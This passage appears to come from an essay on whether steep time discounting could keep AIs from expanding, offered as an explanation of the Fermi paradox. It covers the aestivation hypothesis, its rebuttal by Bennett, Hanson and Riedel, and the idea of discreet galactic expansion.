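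Recent work proposes reasons other than discounting that might keep all AIs from expanding. According to *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might escape the laws of evolution and have no urge to expand. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that civilisations die out through falling populations, and that their machines never become conscious and stop working once their makers are gone. This explanation fails if even one civilisation builds an AI that keeps pursuing goals by itself, which doesn't seem to require consciousness.

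*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers civilisations that seek places where time runs slowly, such as near the black hole at the galaxy's centre. They would at first have little interest in regions far from it. But less time would pass for them while they waited for a distant probe, so an AI that discounts by its own experienced time would find expansion more attractive if it lived near the black hole.

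Ivliev turns the insurance motive for expansion into a formula in which a backup at another star is worth making if the chance of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value of surviving it, exceeds the cost of the backup. The formula leaves out the discount rate, which greatly affects the result. If a catastrophe strikes once in a billion years on average and a backup takes 60 years to set up, then at a discount rate of 3% a year and Shulman's costs, the backup is worth about 400 million times its cost. At 100% a year, it is worth about 2 × 10^−20 times its cost. Ivliev's argument therefore holds at moderate discount rates but not at steep ones.

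### Expansion that nobody would notice

An AI patient enough to expand could still be hard to see. Ivliev expects small probes that sleep for long periods, send few signals and use little of the material around them. Armstrong and Sandberg think an AI could take the galaxy discreetly with only slightly more effort than openly. It could surround a single star with collectors, or put small ones on planets in about a dozen systems, and use that energy to send slow probes everywhere else.

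Searches would probably have missed such probes. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, argues that the absence of known visitors doesn't show that we are alone, because people have barely searched for probes or traces of past visits. But an AI would need a reason to expand so quietly. One that wants as much computation as possible would lose most of a star's energy if it didn't collect the light.

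The sky may look empty because a very patient AI got here first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that an early civilisation might place inconspicuous probes everywhere just to stop others from expanding. A single decision could then explain the empty sky, without thousands of separate AIs having to agree. One reader of a forum post about *That is not dead which can eternal lie* added that the first owner might gain so little from extra resources that it would leave a tiny share to latecomers like us.

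### Waiting for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, describes another reason patient agents might be inactive. Their aestivation hypothesis (to aestivate is to sleep through a hot season) holds that old civilisations have already spread over large regions and are now waiting for the universe to cool.

The argument starts from Landauer's limit, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The same energy can therefore erase twice as many bits at half the temperature. Even a computer that avoids most erasures has to make some to correct errors. The background radiation in space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall to a floor near 3 × 10^−30 degrees. A civilisation that saves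 its energy until then could do up to 10^30 times as much computing with it.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* also assumes that the sleepers are much older than humanity, agree among themselves, can hold their territory against others, and leave the universe looking almost natural while they sleep. Sleepers who never expanded would not explain the silence, because nothing would stop others from filling the sky.

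The wait demands extraordinary patience. A gain of 10^30 after 1.4 trillion years is worth having only if the constant discount rate is below

ln(10^30)/(1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^−11 a year.

An AI just patient enough to send a probe to Andromeda would discount about 200,000 times too steeply. If an AI discounts only the time it experiences, it can sleep through the wait, but the yearly risk of losing everything while it sleeps must stay below the same tiny figure.

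Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković worked out which losses a sleeping civilisation would still want to prevent. A star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its whole life, so a civilisation that can convert matter directly into energy may let the stars burn. Collisions between galaxies throw out far more mass, and the expansion of space carries other galaxies out of reach. By moving matter inwards before that happens, a civilisation could increase the mass of its home cluster of galaxies up to 2,700 times. Preventing either loss would take highly visible engineering, and astronomers see no sign of it. They infer that any sleepers nearby care only about their own region, or don't mind if their regions lose contact.

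One reader in the forum discussion objected that sleepers would still want to collect dust and round up stars that might escape from their galaxies. Another replied that losses can be small next to a gain of 10^30 and still be astronomical. This reader added that the hypothesis gives no special reason to expect every civilisation to share a discount rate near zero.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

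Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics behind the hypothesis. Erasing a bit produces entropy, or disorder, that has to go somewhere. Under Landauer's limit, colder surroundings are an advantage if the entropy goes into the background radiation. But the present universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and can absorb it instead.

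Suppose a civilisation owns a hot body and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the entropy into the cold body. This continues until the temperatures are equal. If the process is perfectly efficient, the number of bits it can erase is

(S_max − S)/ln 2,

where S is the bodies' entropy at the start and S_max is their entropy once they have reached the same temperature. The temperature of the background doesn't appear in the formula, so erasing the bits now costs no more than erasing them in a trillion years. The civilisation also keeps any later gain from a colder sky, as long as it holds the entropy in matter it controls.

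Waiting therefore becomes worthwhile only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling sky is another reason to take more matter. Even inert matter can form a container that traps some of today's radiation, which later serves as a second reservoir at a different temperature. They acknowledge that their model of the background radiation is crude, and that a more realistic one might overturn both sides' conclusions.

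The rebuttal seems to leave little of the original argument for sleeping now. In 2019, Wiblin and Harris added a note to *Where are the aliens?* (2018), an interview with Sandberg, saying that the new paper strongly disputes the theory. The rebuttal also changes what a patient AI should look like. A star that shines into empty space sends its entropy into radiation that nobody controls, so an AI saving for the far future would have good reason to surround the star or take it apart.

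If the aestivation hypothesis were right, an AI with a constant discount rate above about 58% a year would stay at home, and one with a rate below 5 × 10^−11 a year would expand and then sleep. The rates in between span ten orders of magnitude and include every rate measured in language models, so discounting could still explain a silent sky only if almost every AI had a rate outside that range. If Bennett and colleagues are right, even the most patient AIs have no reason to sleep yet, and steep discounting is the only kind that keeps an AI out of sight.
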